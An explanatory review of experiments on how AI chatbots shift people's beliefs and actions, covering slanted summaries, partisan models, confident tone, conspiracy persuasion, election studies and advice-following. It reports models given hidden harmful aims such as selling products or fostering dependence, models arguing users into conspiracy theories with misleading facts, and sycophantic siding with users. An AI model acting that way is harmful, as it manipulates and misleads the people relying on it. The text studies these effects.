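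The default result is also less secure than the others because it depends on pooling all readers. When Shu and colleagues looked separately at liberal, moderate and conservative readers, the deliberately liberal summaries moved all three groups by about 0.2 points, and the conservative ones significantly moved only conservatives. The default summaries had no significant effect in any group. This might be only because small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but the researchers' Bayesian analysis, which can measure support for there being no effect, found moderate support for that in each group.

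Wikipedia is not a neutral baseline either. The experiment shows that two accounts of the same events leave readers with different opinions, but it doesn't show which account is closer to neutral. It also covered only two events, though GPT-4o's default summaries leaned liberal for a wide range of similar events, even without the instruction to act as a historian.

A model can also introduce a slant when it summarises a text the user supplies. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that summaries from five families of models changed the sentiment of their source in 26.42% of cases. They had GPT-4o-mini label each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and counted the pairs with different labels. Some of those differences will be labelling errors. The change still seems to matter to readers, since people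 were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself.

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared news summaries by 27 models with summaries by people, looking for framing, which it defines as selective emphasis and omission. The human summaries contained framing too, but the models' summaries often contained more. Rates were higher for science and public health, subjects on which many readers would expect a neutral account.

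### Talking to a partisan model

Having a conversation is less passive than reading a summary, because a user can ask for the other side. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) let 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, talk freely with GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made the model liberal, conservative or neutral, and the researchers did not mention that it might be biased. In one task, participants learned about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. They mostly treated the model as a search engine. About 81% of first messages asked what the topic was, and only about 6% of participants asked for the model's opinion.

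The partisan models still shifted people's views, including those of people from the other party. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who talked to the conservative model had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger shift in its direction, compared with Democrats who talked to the neutral one. Republicans moved away from the conservative position after talking to the liberal model. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative model reduced support in both parties, but the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one. Fisher and colleagues think this is because the neutral model had already moved both parties in a liberal direction, leaving little room for more. If so, the neutral model, intended as the unbiased control, also influenced people.

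In a second task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They drew up a budget, discussed it with the model and then revised it. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

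The partisan models swayed people mostly through emphasis. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between the partisan and neutral models in their use of persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority. But the conservative model's answers brought up citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal model's brought up equity and vulnerable residents. These are all legitimate considerations in drawing up a city budget, so a reader checking an answer for mistakes would find little to object to.

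An answer may influence people even if they don't think it is neutral. About 54% of the participants who used a partisan model recognised that it was biased, and they showed no sign of being influenced less than the others. This evidence is fairly weak, because people who notice bias may differ in other ways from people who don't, and the groups were too small to reveal a modest difference. Participants who said they knew more than most people about AI seemed somewhat harder to influence, but only in a few comparisons.

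### What makes a fluent answer convincing

Research on learning suggests that, from early childhood, people form stronger and longer-lasting beliefs when a source seems confident and knowledgeable. In conversation, people show doubt by saying "I think", pausing or correcting themselves. A chatbot's prose usually has few of these signs, so a guess can look the same as a well-supported answer. Timing may also matter, because people tend to ask a chatbot when they are unsure, which is when they are easiest to influence. Once they have an answer, they become less curious and give later evidence less weight. Repetition may then strengthen the belief.

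This argument extends findings about people learning from other people, and it seems to predict that the most confident chatbot will be the most convincing. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, tested a version of that prediction with 304 people and found it only partly right. Participants rated a claim from 0 (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to 100, read an AI's answer and rated the claim again. Half of the claims were factual and half were opinions. The answers contained either one fact and one citation or several of each with statistics, and came in three tones:

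- hedged, with words like "might" or "I'm not sure";
- plain, with neither hedges nor emphasis;
- emphatic, with words like "undoubtedly".

Wu and colleagues distinguish a belief *switch*, in which the user changes sides, from a belief *shift*, the distance the user moves towards the AI's position. If the AI says a claim is true, a user who goes from 40 to 65 has switched and one who goes from 10 to 35 has not, although both have shifted by 25 points. An experiment that recorded only final verdicts would miss the second user's shift.

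Detailed answers more than doubled the odds of a switch and added about 4 points to the shift. Compared with hedged answers, plain ones doubled the odds of a switch and added about 6 points to the shift. Emphatic answers added about 3 points but did not significantly increase switching, perhaps because the strong language made some people suspicious. The model used the plain tone by default, so a developer could end up with the most persuasive of the three styles without tuning a chatbot for persuasion.

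Participants in this experiment were often right to move towards the AI's position. Its answers to the factual questions were always correct, and participants' accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. Citations and statistics are also evidence, so a reasonable person should give them some weight. The experiment cannot separate the effect of that evidence from the effect of an answer merely seeming thorough.

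Participants did not always follow the AI. Their opinions stayed the same in 22.1% of trials and moved away from the AI's position in 19.3%, or 12.2% after accounting for participants who had misread which side the AI was on. People with strong initial opinions moved less.

### How accurate do users think chatbots are?

Trusting a confident answer is reasonable if confident answers are usually right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well users can judge whether a model's answer is right. The probability that a model assigns to its answer (its internal confidence) tracks its accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice questions. Users see only an explanation, never this probability, and in the experiments 301 people used such explanations to estimate how likely the model was to be right.

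People tended to overestimate the accuracy of answers when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, so that explanations expressed doubt when that confidence was low, people judged the accuracy of the answers considerably better. Much of the error therefore came from the wording of the explanations, and users did respond to expressions of doubt.

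The models in those experiments (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are old, and the researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which should narrow the gap on ordinary questions. But *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that more recent models were still more confident than accurate on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. So even a chatbot that faithfully reported its confidence would tend to mislead users on hard questions, where they are least able to check the answer.

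Having an answer available also seems to make people more likely to think they know enough to have a view. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. These details rarely appear in online text, and the AI's advice was nearly always wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%.

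Participants in those two experiments could guess without penalty, so their answers might not have reflected their beliefs. In the next experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues also asked how confident people were. Without AI, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 and 28% of answers were correct. With AI, confidence rose to 75.9 and accuracy fell to 10%. Even when participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, confidence among those with AI was 73.5. Many participants therefore seem to have believed what they were told. In the last experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, as summaries now do in search engines, and refusals fell from 35% to 1%.

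The researchers chose these questions to make the AI fail, so the results are weak evidence of how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. But they fit the argument about timing, because the participants had a question and little knowledge of their own, and almost any answer was enough to end their doubt.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call the general pattern of adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They reserve "cognitive offloading" for using a tool strategically while still thinking for oneself. Cognitive surrender is close to what Guingrich and colleagues call "belief offloading", but surrender covers only the moment when someone accepts the answer.

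Their experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. In the first experiment, 359 people attempted seven puzzles, some with no help and others with a chatbot they could consult. On each puzzle, the chatbot randomly gave either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

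People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Having the chatbot raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

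In Iizuka's model, careful readers gained a great deal by choosing which of a chatbot's claims to accept. Here people gained only a few percentage points, since about 50% of the chatbot's answers were right, compared with about 54% of the answers they accepted.

However, the 79.8% figure somewhat exaggerates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were ones that tempt people anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Many of those who followed a wrong answer would probably have made the same mistake without the chatbot. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 points, is a fairer measure. The word "surrender" also describes a state of mind that the experiments did not observe directly. Someone who read the explanation, thought about it and found it convincing would count as having surrendered.

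Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a better reasoner can be sensible. They also found large differences between people. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

### Do people accept a claim first and doubt it later?

Psychologists disagree about whether people believe a claim as soon as they understand it. Descartes thought that people first understand a claim and then decide whether to accept it. Spinoza thought that understanding a claim already involves accepting it, and that rejecting it is a separate, later step. Daniel Gilbert revived Spinoza's view in the early 1990s. In one experiment, he and his colleagues showed people statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "a monishna is a star", and then told them whether each statement was true or false. On some trials,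 a tone interrupted people as they took this in. The interruption made them more likely to remember false statements as true, but not to remember true ones as false. Gilbert concluded that people had believed each statement when they read it, and that the interruption had stopped them from rejecting the false ones.

Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov challenged this conclusion in 2005. You learn almost nothing from being told that a monishna is *not* a star, so people may not bother to remember it. When Hasson and his colleagues used statements that were informative even if false, interruptions no longer had this effect.

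In 2010, Dan Sperber and colleagues named the rival view epistemic vigilance. They argued that people must have ways of filtering what they hear, because speakers would otherwise exploit them with false claims until listening was no longer worthwhile. Listeners judge whether the source is competent and well-meaning, and whether the content fits with what they already believe. On this view, understanding a claim takes only provisional trust, which the listener can withdraw at once.

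The two views make different predictions about chatbots. If Gilbert is right, readers accept each sentence by default and need time, effort and some reason to go back and reject it. Fluent text gives them few reasons, and a long answer takes up most of their attention, so tired or hurried readers should accept even claims they would normally doubt. If Sperber is right, readers should quickly reject whatever clashes with what they know, and should discount a chatbot that has given them bad answers before. They would believe fluent text mainly because it passes their checks. The text is coherent and polite, the chatbot seems to have nothing to gain, and readers often know too little about the subject to notice a clash. Under both views, readers could accept a slanted but accurate summary, because it contains no false statement to reject.

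Moral advice is a useful test because people can check it against their own moral views. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday dilemmas, such as one in which someone agrees to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Advice from GPT-4o influenced people's judgments equally whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to a human philosopher, even though people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

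Their second experiment tested vigilance towards the source. The 490 participants first asked a chatbot called AdviceAI about problems of their own choosing. The researchers had instructed it to give half of them useless advice. It told one person with idle teammates to try interpretive dance and buy potted plants. This half rated it −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, while the others rated it 38. AdviceAI then gave everyone the same sensible-sounding advice about a dilemma. Landes and colleagues found no evidence that this advice was any less persuasive to the participants who had received useless advice. These participants' rating of AdviceAI also rose to about zero, so its bad record seems to have mattered little to them once its advice sounded plausible.

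The content of the advice mattered more. In a third experiment, with 663 people, AdviceAI always recommended the selfish option. It gave good reasons, no reasons (only a neutral restatement of the dilemma) or absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none. Advice with no reasons moved the average judgment about 7 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale, while advice with absurd reasons moved it about 7 points the other way.

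Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a chatbot's recommendation unless they see something obviously wrong with it. *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, also found that participants accepted moral advice no more readily when it came with reasons. The same was true when they thought the advice came from a human moral adviser, so people may treat advice this way in general.

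The third experiment can be read in other ways. A restatement of the laptop dilemma mentions the extra $100, so readers may have supplied the selfish reason themselves. The researchers had not predicted the backfire. No group answered twice without advice, so part of the move away from the selfish option could be ordinary drift between the two answers. The gap of about 14 points between absurd reasons and no reasons is more reliable, because drift would have affected both groups.

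These results fit a limited form of vigilance better than either theory in full. People noticed absurd content and did not simply absorb it, but they made little use of what they knew about the source. Gilbert's theory can also explain this, since participants had as much time as they needed to reject what they had read. Limiting that time should better distinguish the theories, and Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. People followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often with the time limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). But running out of time counted as a wrong answer, which may have hidden some of the effect, and in the pooled experiments people under time pressure were less likely to reject a wrong answer and solve the puzzle themselves. Neither result settles the dispute, because solving a puzzle takes time whether or not people have already accepted the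 chatbot's answer. A better test would interrupt people while they read chatbot answers containing claims they already know enough to reject.

Vigilance also depends on incentives and feedback. Payments and penalties alone made little difference in the film experiments, where people with AI declined at most 8% of the questions. When Shaw and Nave paid people for each correct answer and immediately told them whether it was right, people rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, up from 20.0%. The feedback may matter more than the payment, since it shows users that a fluent answer can be wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot about a strike in 1919 gets no such feedback, and an answer key couldn't show them that the summary stressed one side's grievances over the other's.

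## How far does one conversation move a belief, and does the change last?

A chatbot instructed to change people's minds should move them further than a default summary with an unrequested slant, so experiments with such chatbots give a rough upper limit on how far one conversation can move a belief. Nearly all of these experiments use ratings from 0 to 100.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

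The best-known experiment tested belief in conspiracy theories, which has a reputation for resisting evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo summarized the theory in one sentence, and participants rated how confident they were that it was true. The 2,190 people who rated it above 50 then had a three-round conversation with the model, knowing it was an AI, for about eight minutes. In the treatment group, the model received the participant's reasons and argued against them. In the control group, the conversation was about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats.

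In the first of two studies, belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (*d* = 1.15). In the second, which asked about conspiracy theories in a less leading way, the difference was 12.3 points (*d* = 0.79). Among people who believed that fraud had decided the 2020 US election, or made a similar claim, the effect was 10.6 points.

Costello and colleagues recontacted the participants in the first study after 10 days and two months. On average, belief in the theory had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation. About 14% of participants did not return, but even if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

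The conversation also slightly reduced belief in conspiracy theories it had not covered. Participants' average belief in 15 well-known conspiracy theories fell by 3.1 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. Two months later, the treatment group's average was still 2.5 points below where it had started. A cascade would produce this kind of change, though this one was much smaller than the change in the belief discussed.

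All these figures come from the original manuscript, and the corrected ones may differ. The study's entry in a public data archive, *Data from* (2024), gained a file of correction data in September 2026, and the entry's abstract counts 2,044 believers in the main analyses. Other experiments support the basic result. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested 955 people. Their belief fell by about 12 points whether the researchers described the chatbot as an AI or as a human, according to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*.

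### Talking people into them

A chatbot can also raise belief in a conspiracy theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, asked 2,724 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, and kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75. They randomly assigned each person to a version of GPT-4o that argued for or against the theory. In the first of three experiments, they used a model with nearly all its safeguards removed. In the second they used the standard model, and in the third they told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

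| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.7 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Standard, accurate claims only | 818 | +4.8 points | −11.2 points |

In the first two experiments, the model raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and OpenAI's safeguards made no significant difference. Participants thought the chatbot promoting the theory gave stronger arguments and more new information than the one arguing against it, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to the one promoting it.

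These experiments had no control group that discussed a neutral topic. The gap of about 26 points between the two groups in the first experiment is reliable, but its division into 14 points up and 12 points down is less certain without such a control. The values of *d* are about 1 partly because the researchers admitted only people with middling ratings, which kept the standard deviation to about 12 points.

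After the conversation, the researchers told people who had talked to the promoting chatbot that it had misled them with some false claims, and checked that they understood this. A second chatbot then corrected those claims one by one. In the first experiment this cut belief by 17.7 points, leaving it lower than it had been at the start. The result shows that people readily give up a belief they acquired minutes ago, but a correction would probably do less outside an experiment, where few people get a warning this clear or this soon.

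The instruction to use only accurate claims made the model less persuasive in two ways. In about 15% of conversations, the model did not really argue for the theory, and these conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average. In many of them, it began by supporting the theory but turned against it as it brought in facts. When the model kept arguing for the theory, it was still much less persuasive than the standard version.

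Accuracy did not remove the effect completely, though. In all three experiments, belief still rose by 8 to 13 points in the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims. The model could mention suspicious facts without the context that explained them.

### What an average shift can hide

An average shift of 12 points does not mean that a typical person moved by 12 points. Suppose ten people each rate a theory at 70 before a conversation that argues against it, and their average afterwards is 58. At least three things could have happened:

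| What happened | Average change | Average size of change, ignoring direction | People who end below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten fall by 12 | −12 | 12 | 0 |
| Two fall by 60, eight stay put | −12 | 12 | 2 |
| Six fall by 30, four rise by 15 | −12 | 24 | 6 |

An average drop of 12 points in ten people's belief after a conversation can come from very different changes. All ten may have dropped 12 points, becoming slightly less sure of something they still believe. Two may have dropped 60 points and changed their minds, while the other eight stayed the same. Or six may have changed their minds while the other four became more convinced.

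In the actual results, some people's beliefs changed much more than others'. In the first 2024 study, 27.4% of the treatment group ended with belief below 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group. In the first 2026 experiment, the chatbot that argued against a theory and the one that promoted it produced similar average changes, but large changes were more common with the first. Belief fell by 40 points or more in 16% of people whose chatbot argued against the theory, and rose by that much in only 8% of people whose chatbot promoted it. The promoting chatbot more often produced small changes. It seems to have persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth to it, while the debunking chatbot persuaded fewer people to abandon a theory almost completely.

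Direction mattered even more in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on hidden aims. In it, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Some versions of the model had a harmful hidden aim, such as selling a product or making the user dependent on AI. Others had one meant to benefit the user, and the control versions had none. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement, such as that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the investments are risky.

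In the study by Shen and colleagues, ratings changed by 15.7 points on average, and the median change was close to zero. The average ignores direction and includes people whose chatbot had no hidden aim, so it is not directly comparable with the results of the conspiracy experiments. The study reports an effect size of about 0.15 and a standard deviation of about 22 points, which suggests a net movement of only about 3 points. People whose chatbot had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the belief that served it, which is a better sign of influence than the average change. Most of the existing tools the researchers tried for detecting manipulative language could not predict how far a person's belief would move.

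### Elections and policies

In late 2025, researchers including David Rand and Gordon Pennycook published experiments from three national elections. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* describes the American one, in which 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that promoted either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. The researchers had told the chatbot to be respectful, rely on facts and acknowledge the other person's views. It slightly strengthened the views of people who already agreed with it and had a larger effect on those who did not. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, put this at roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Science News' *Chatbots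 spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the pro-Trump chatbot also moved Harris voters towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

A shift of a few points on a preference scale could matter in a close election, but it doesn't necessarily change a person's vote. Someone whose liking for Harris rises from 5 to 9 out of 100 will still vote for Trump.

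Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes some chatbots more persuasive than others by varying the model, its training and its instructions. They collected 76,977 responses from adults in Britain. People in the treatment groups discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, while the control group had no persuasive conversation. On average, a treatment conversation lasted nine minutes and moved opinions by about 9 points.

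| Change | Additional persuasion |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message by the same model | 2.9 to 3.6 points |
| Ten times more computing power in pretraining | 1.6 points |
| GPT-4o as post-trained in March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 points |
| A second model choosing the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 points |
| An instruction to give facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
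| Information about the user | 0.4 points |

Information about the user made little difference to how persuasive chatbots were, although many people have worried that they will tailor arguments to each person's character and background. Post-training could matter more than a large increase in scale. In one technique, a model that had learned from earlier conversations which replies changed people's opinions was used to choose among possible replies. This raised the effect of a small Llama model, cheap enough for almost anyone to run, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

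The advantage of conversation over a printed message is less settled. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues had a much larger sample, so their result probably deserves more weight.

The instruction to give facts and evidence was the most effective of the eight strategies tested, which included storytelling and appeals to the user's moral values. The more checkable claims a model made, the more it persuaded, by about 0.3 points per claim. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. The instruction to give facts and evidence lowered the accuracy of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations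 of model, training and instructions, the effect reached 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to give many facts probably runs out of good ones.

Assessing the objection from testimony requires comparing models with human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people in Britain discuss policies by text with either a human or one of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without telling them which. Ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points and elite debaters by 8.3, compared with a conversation about something unrelated. The models moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters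 did. This advantage disappeared when the researchers slowed the models down and made them write messages as short as the debaters', even against debaters who had since had coaching. The slower models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Much of a chatbot's advantage over a human persuader therefore seems to come from how much it can say in the time available. However, the humans in this experiment were strangers, and a friend might be more persuasive.

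### Does the evidence do the persuading?

Some of these researchers are fairly hopeful about their results. They think people change their minds mostly because the chatbot gives them relevant evidence, and that earlier attempts to correct conspiracy theories failed because the evidence was too general. A professional fact-checker judged 127 of 128 claims from the 2024 conversations to be true. If people gave up false theories because they heard good arguments against them, they acted reasonably, and the chatbot improved their beliefs.

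Several results support this view. *Just the facts* varied how the chatbot argued against conspiracy theories, and the effect disappeared only when the chatbot was told to persuade people without presenting counterevidence. Describing the chatbot as a human made no difference in the study of 955 people, so the effect does not depend on a special faith in machines. In the 2024 study, about 1% of participants named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall significantly, though there were too few of them to conclude much more.

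People can respond to evidence even when they can't tell whether it is sound. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People whose partner had said more false things were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied or made things up. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o was as good at promoting theories as at attacking them until the researchers told it to stick to the truth. It then became better at attacking them, because an honest case for a conspiracy theory is usually weaker than one against it.

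The hopeful view is therefore right about how these conversations persuade, and it explains why they can correct errors that other methods have not. It is less reassuring about what people will end up believing, because that depends largely on how accurate the chatbot is and what it leaves out, and users can seldom judge either.

### How much of the change lasts

Changes in political opinions have faded much more than changes in conspiracy beliefs. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the election experiments, reports that about a third of the effect remained after a month. In the 2025 study of British policy issues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

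The longest follow-up comes from the experiment with human persuaders. Five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 of the participants rate the same policies again. In this group, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

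Changes in feelings about other people may fade even faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats spent five minutes talking to a chatbot about how Republicans think about environmental policy. They felt warmer towards Republicans afterwards, but most of the effect had gone within a week. By contrast, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes in moral judgements that were still there after two weeks. This evidence is weak because the study had only about 50 participants and the result was barely significant.

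Nobody has fully explained why the effects on conspiracy beliefs lasted so much better than the effects on policy views. Costello and colleagues suggest that participants thought carefully about the arguments, and older research on persuasion associates careful thought with lasting change. But the policy conversations were also full of arguments, and their effects faded. Another possibility is that the debunking chatbot attacked the particular reasons a person had given for a belief. People may find it hard to rely on a piece of evidence again after learning that it was false or had an ordinary explanation. A chatbot arguing for a policy mostly adds new facts, which people can forget. Effects on political views may also fade because people keep hearing arguments on both sides from the news and from each other. To test these explanations, researchers would have to change both kinds of belief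 in the same experiment and follow them for the same length of time.

### Objections to the experiments

Most participants took online surveys for money and may have read a chatbot's arguments more patiently than people would outside a study. Costello and colleagues partly addressed this in 2024 by repeating their experiment with a survey supplier whose respondents are relatively inattentive, and the effect was still 11 points. The repeat still excluded people who would never agree to discuss their beliefs with an AI, and committed believers may be especially likely to refuse.

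The choice of topic could also inflate the results. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned people a policy issue at random, and many participants had probably never thought much about theirs, which would make their opinions easier to move. The conspiracy experiments are less open to this objection because participants chose the theory themselves. In the 2024 study, the beliefs of participants who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world still moved, but only by 5.8 points.

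A harder problem is that participants may say what they think the researchers want to hear. After a chatbot has spent eight minutes attacking a theory, participants who see the same question again can easily guess the desired answer. The best evidence against this explanation comes from *Just the facts*, in which people whose chatbot tried to persuade them without counterevidence could guess the desired answer just as easily, yet their belief did not fall. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, telling participants that a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. If they had mainly been trying to please the researchers, this clearer hint about the purpose should have moved their ratings more.

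Hackenburg and colleagues also reply that politeness or careless answering could hardly produce effects that last for months. This is convincing for the part of the effect that lasted, but it doesn't apply to the other 11 points. Those may have faded because participants forgot or heard the other side, or they may never have reflected sincere belief. The 2024 conspiracy results are less open to this doubt because almost all of the effect remained after two months, although people who return to the same survey may remember their last answer and repeat it.

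When people rate their beliefs within minutes of a conversation, the chatbot's arguments are also still fresh and nobody has had a chance to contradict them, so an immediate shift of 13 points is a poor predictor of what a group will believe a year later.

People outside experiments may rarely have conversations like these. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), 3,160 people received a chatbot for everyday use. For some, it looked for chances to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. This had little effect, mainly because the subject seldom came up, but a single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study was highly effective.

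The chatbot in that study had to wait for users to mention a political subject that few of them cared about. People ask about their money, health or relationships without prompting, and a slanted answer reaches them when they want advice. The experiment by Shen and colleagues comes closest to this situation, but it measured beliefs only at the end of the conversation, so it cannot show whether the changes lasted.

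## Do people act on what a chatbot tells them?

Someone can rate a conspiracy theory 12 points lower after talking to a chatbot and still behave as before. They may have changed their mind, or they may have agreed with it only until the survey ended. Guingrich and colleagues therefore require commitment as well as uptake. On their account, people merely entertain a claim until they reason from it or act on it.

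An action is usually better evidence of belief than a rating, because acting takes effort or carries risk. But people also act for reasons unrelated to any new belief, so a researcher who sees someone follow a chatbot's advice still has to find out why.

### Following personal advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) measured how often people do what a chatbot suggests. They recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK, who each chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered questions about it. Most then discussed that topic with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a randomly chosen control group talked to it about hobbies or interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants came back and reported what they had done.

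In the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the control group, who received suggestions about hobbies. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the rate only from 73.6% to 77.7%. People followed advice on serious matters nearly as readily as on small ones, and 62% of those who described their problem as very severe said they followed it.

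People did not become more careful as the stakes rose, which Luettgau and colleagues find worrying. Not taking more care would be a mistake if the advice also got worse, but there is little sign that it did. The researchers reviewed the messages that their safety filter had flagged and judged only 0.09% of everything the model wrote to be potentially harmful. The filter had replaced those messages before anyone saw them. Most participants who followed the advice were therefore following sensible suggestions.

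It is also unclear how much the chatbot changed what people did. Someone it told to see a doctor about a sore knee may have been planning to go anyway, and the study had no group that thought about the same problem without a chatbot. People were somewhat more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which suggests that the advice did make a difference. But the researchers did not vary how surprising the advice was, and they relied on participants' own reports, which may be inaccurate or too flattering.

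Following the advice did not leave people better off than talking about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. People who followed advice reported greater improvements than those who did not, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies, possibly because people who are ready to make changes are more likely both to take advice and to feel better. Everyone in the study talked to a chatbot, so the study could not test whether either conversation was better than none.

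Following advice is different from believing the explanation for it. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that they sleep badly because they look at their phone in bed, and suggests leaving it in another room. They might try this for a week without accepting the explanation, since it takes little effort. They might also accept the explanation and keep the phone by the bed. Luettgau and colleagues asked about the advice but not the explanation, so the 75.6% includes an unknown number of people who acted without forming a new belief. Some of the others may have formed one without acting on it.

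An experiment could separate following a chatbot's advice from believing its reasons by giving everyone the same advice for different reasons. One chatbot might suggest talking to a partner this weekend because the partner has been inconsiderate, and another because the partner seems overworked. If users believe the reason they hear, the two groups should handle the talk differently and keep treating their partners differently afterwards.

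### Advice that takes the user's side

A chatbot that calls someone's partner inconsiderate may be showing sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common this is when people describe their own behaviour. Across 11 models, AI endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

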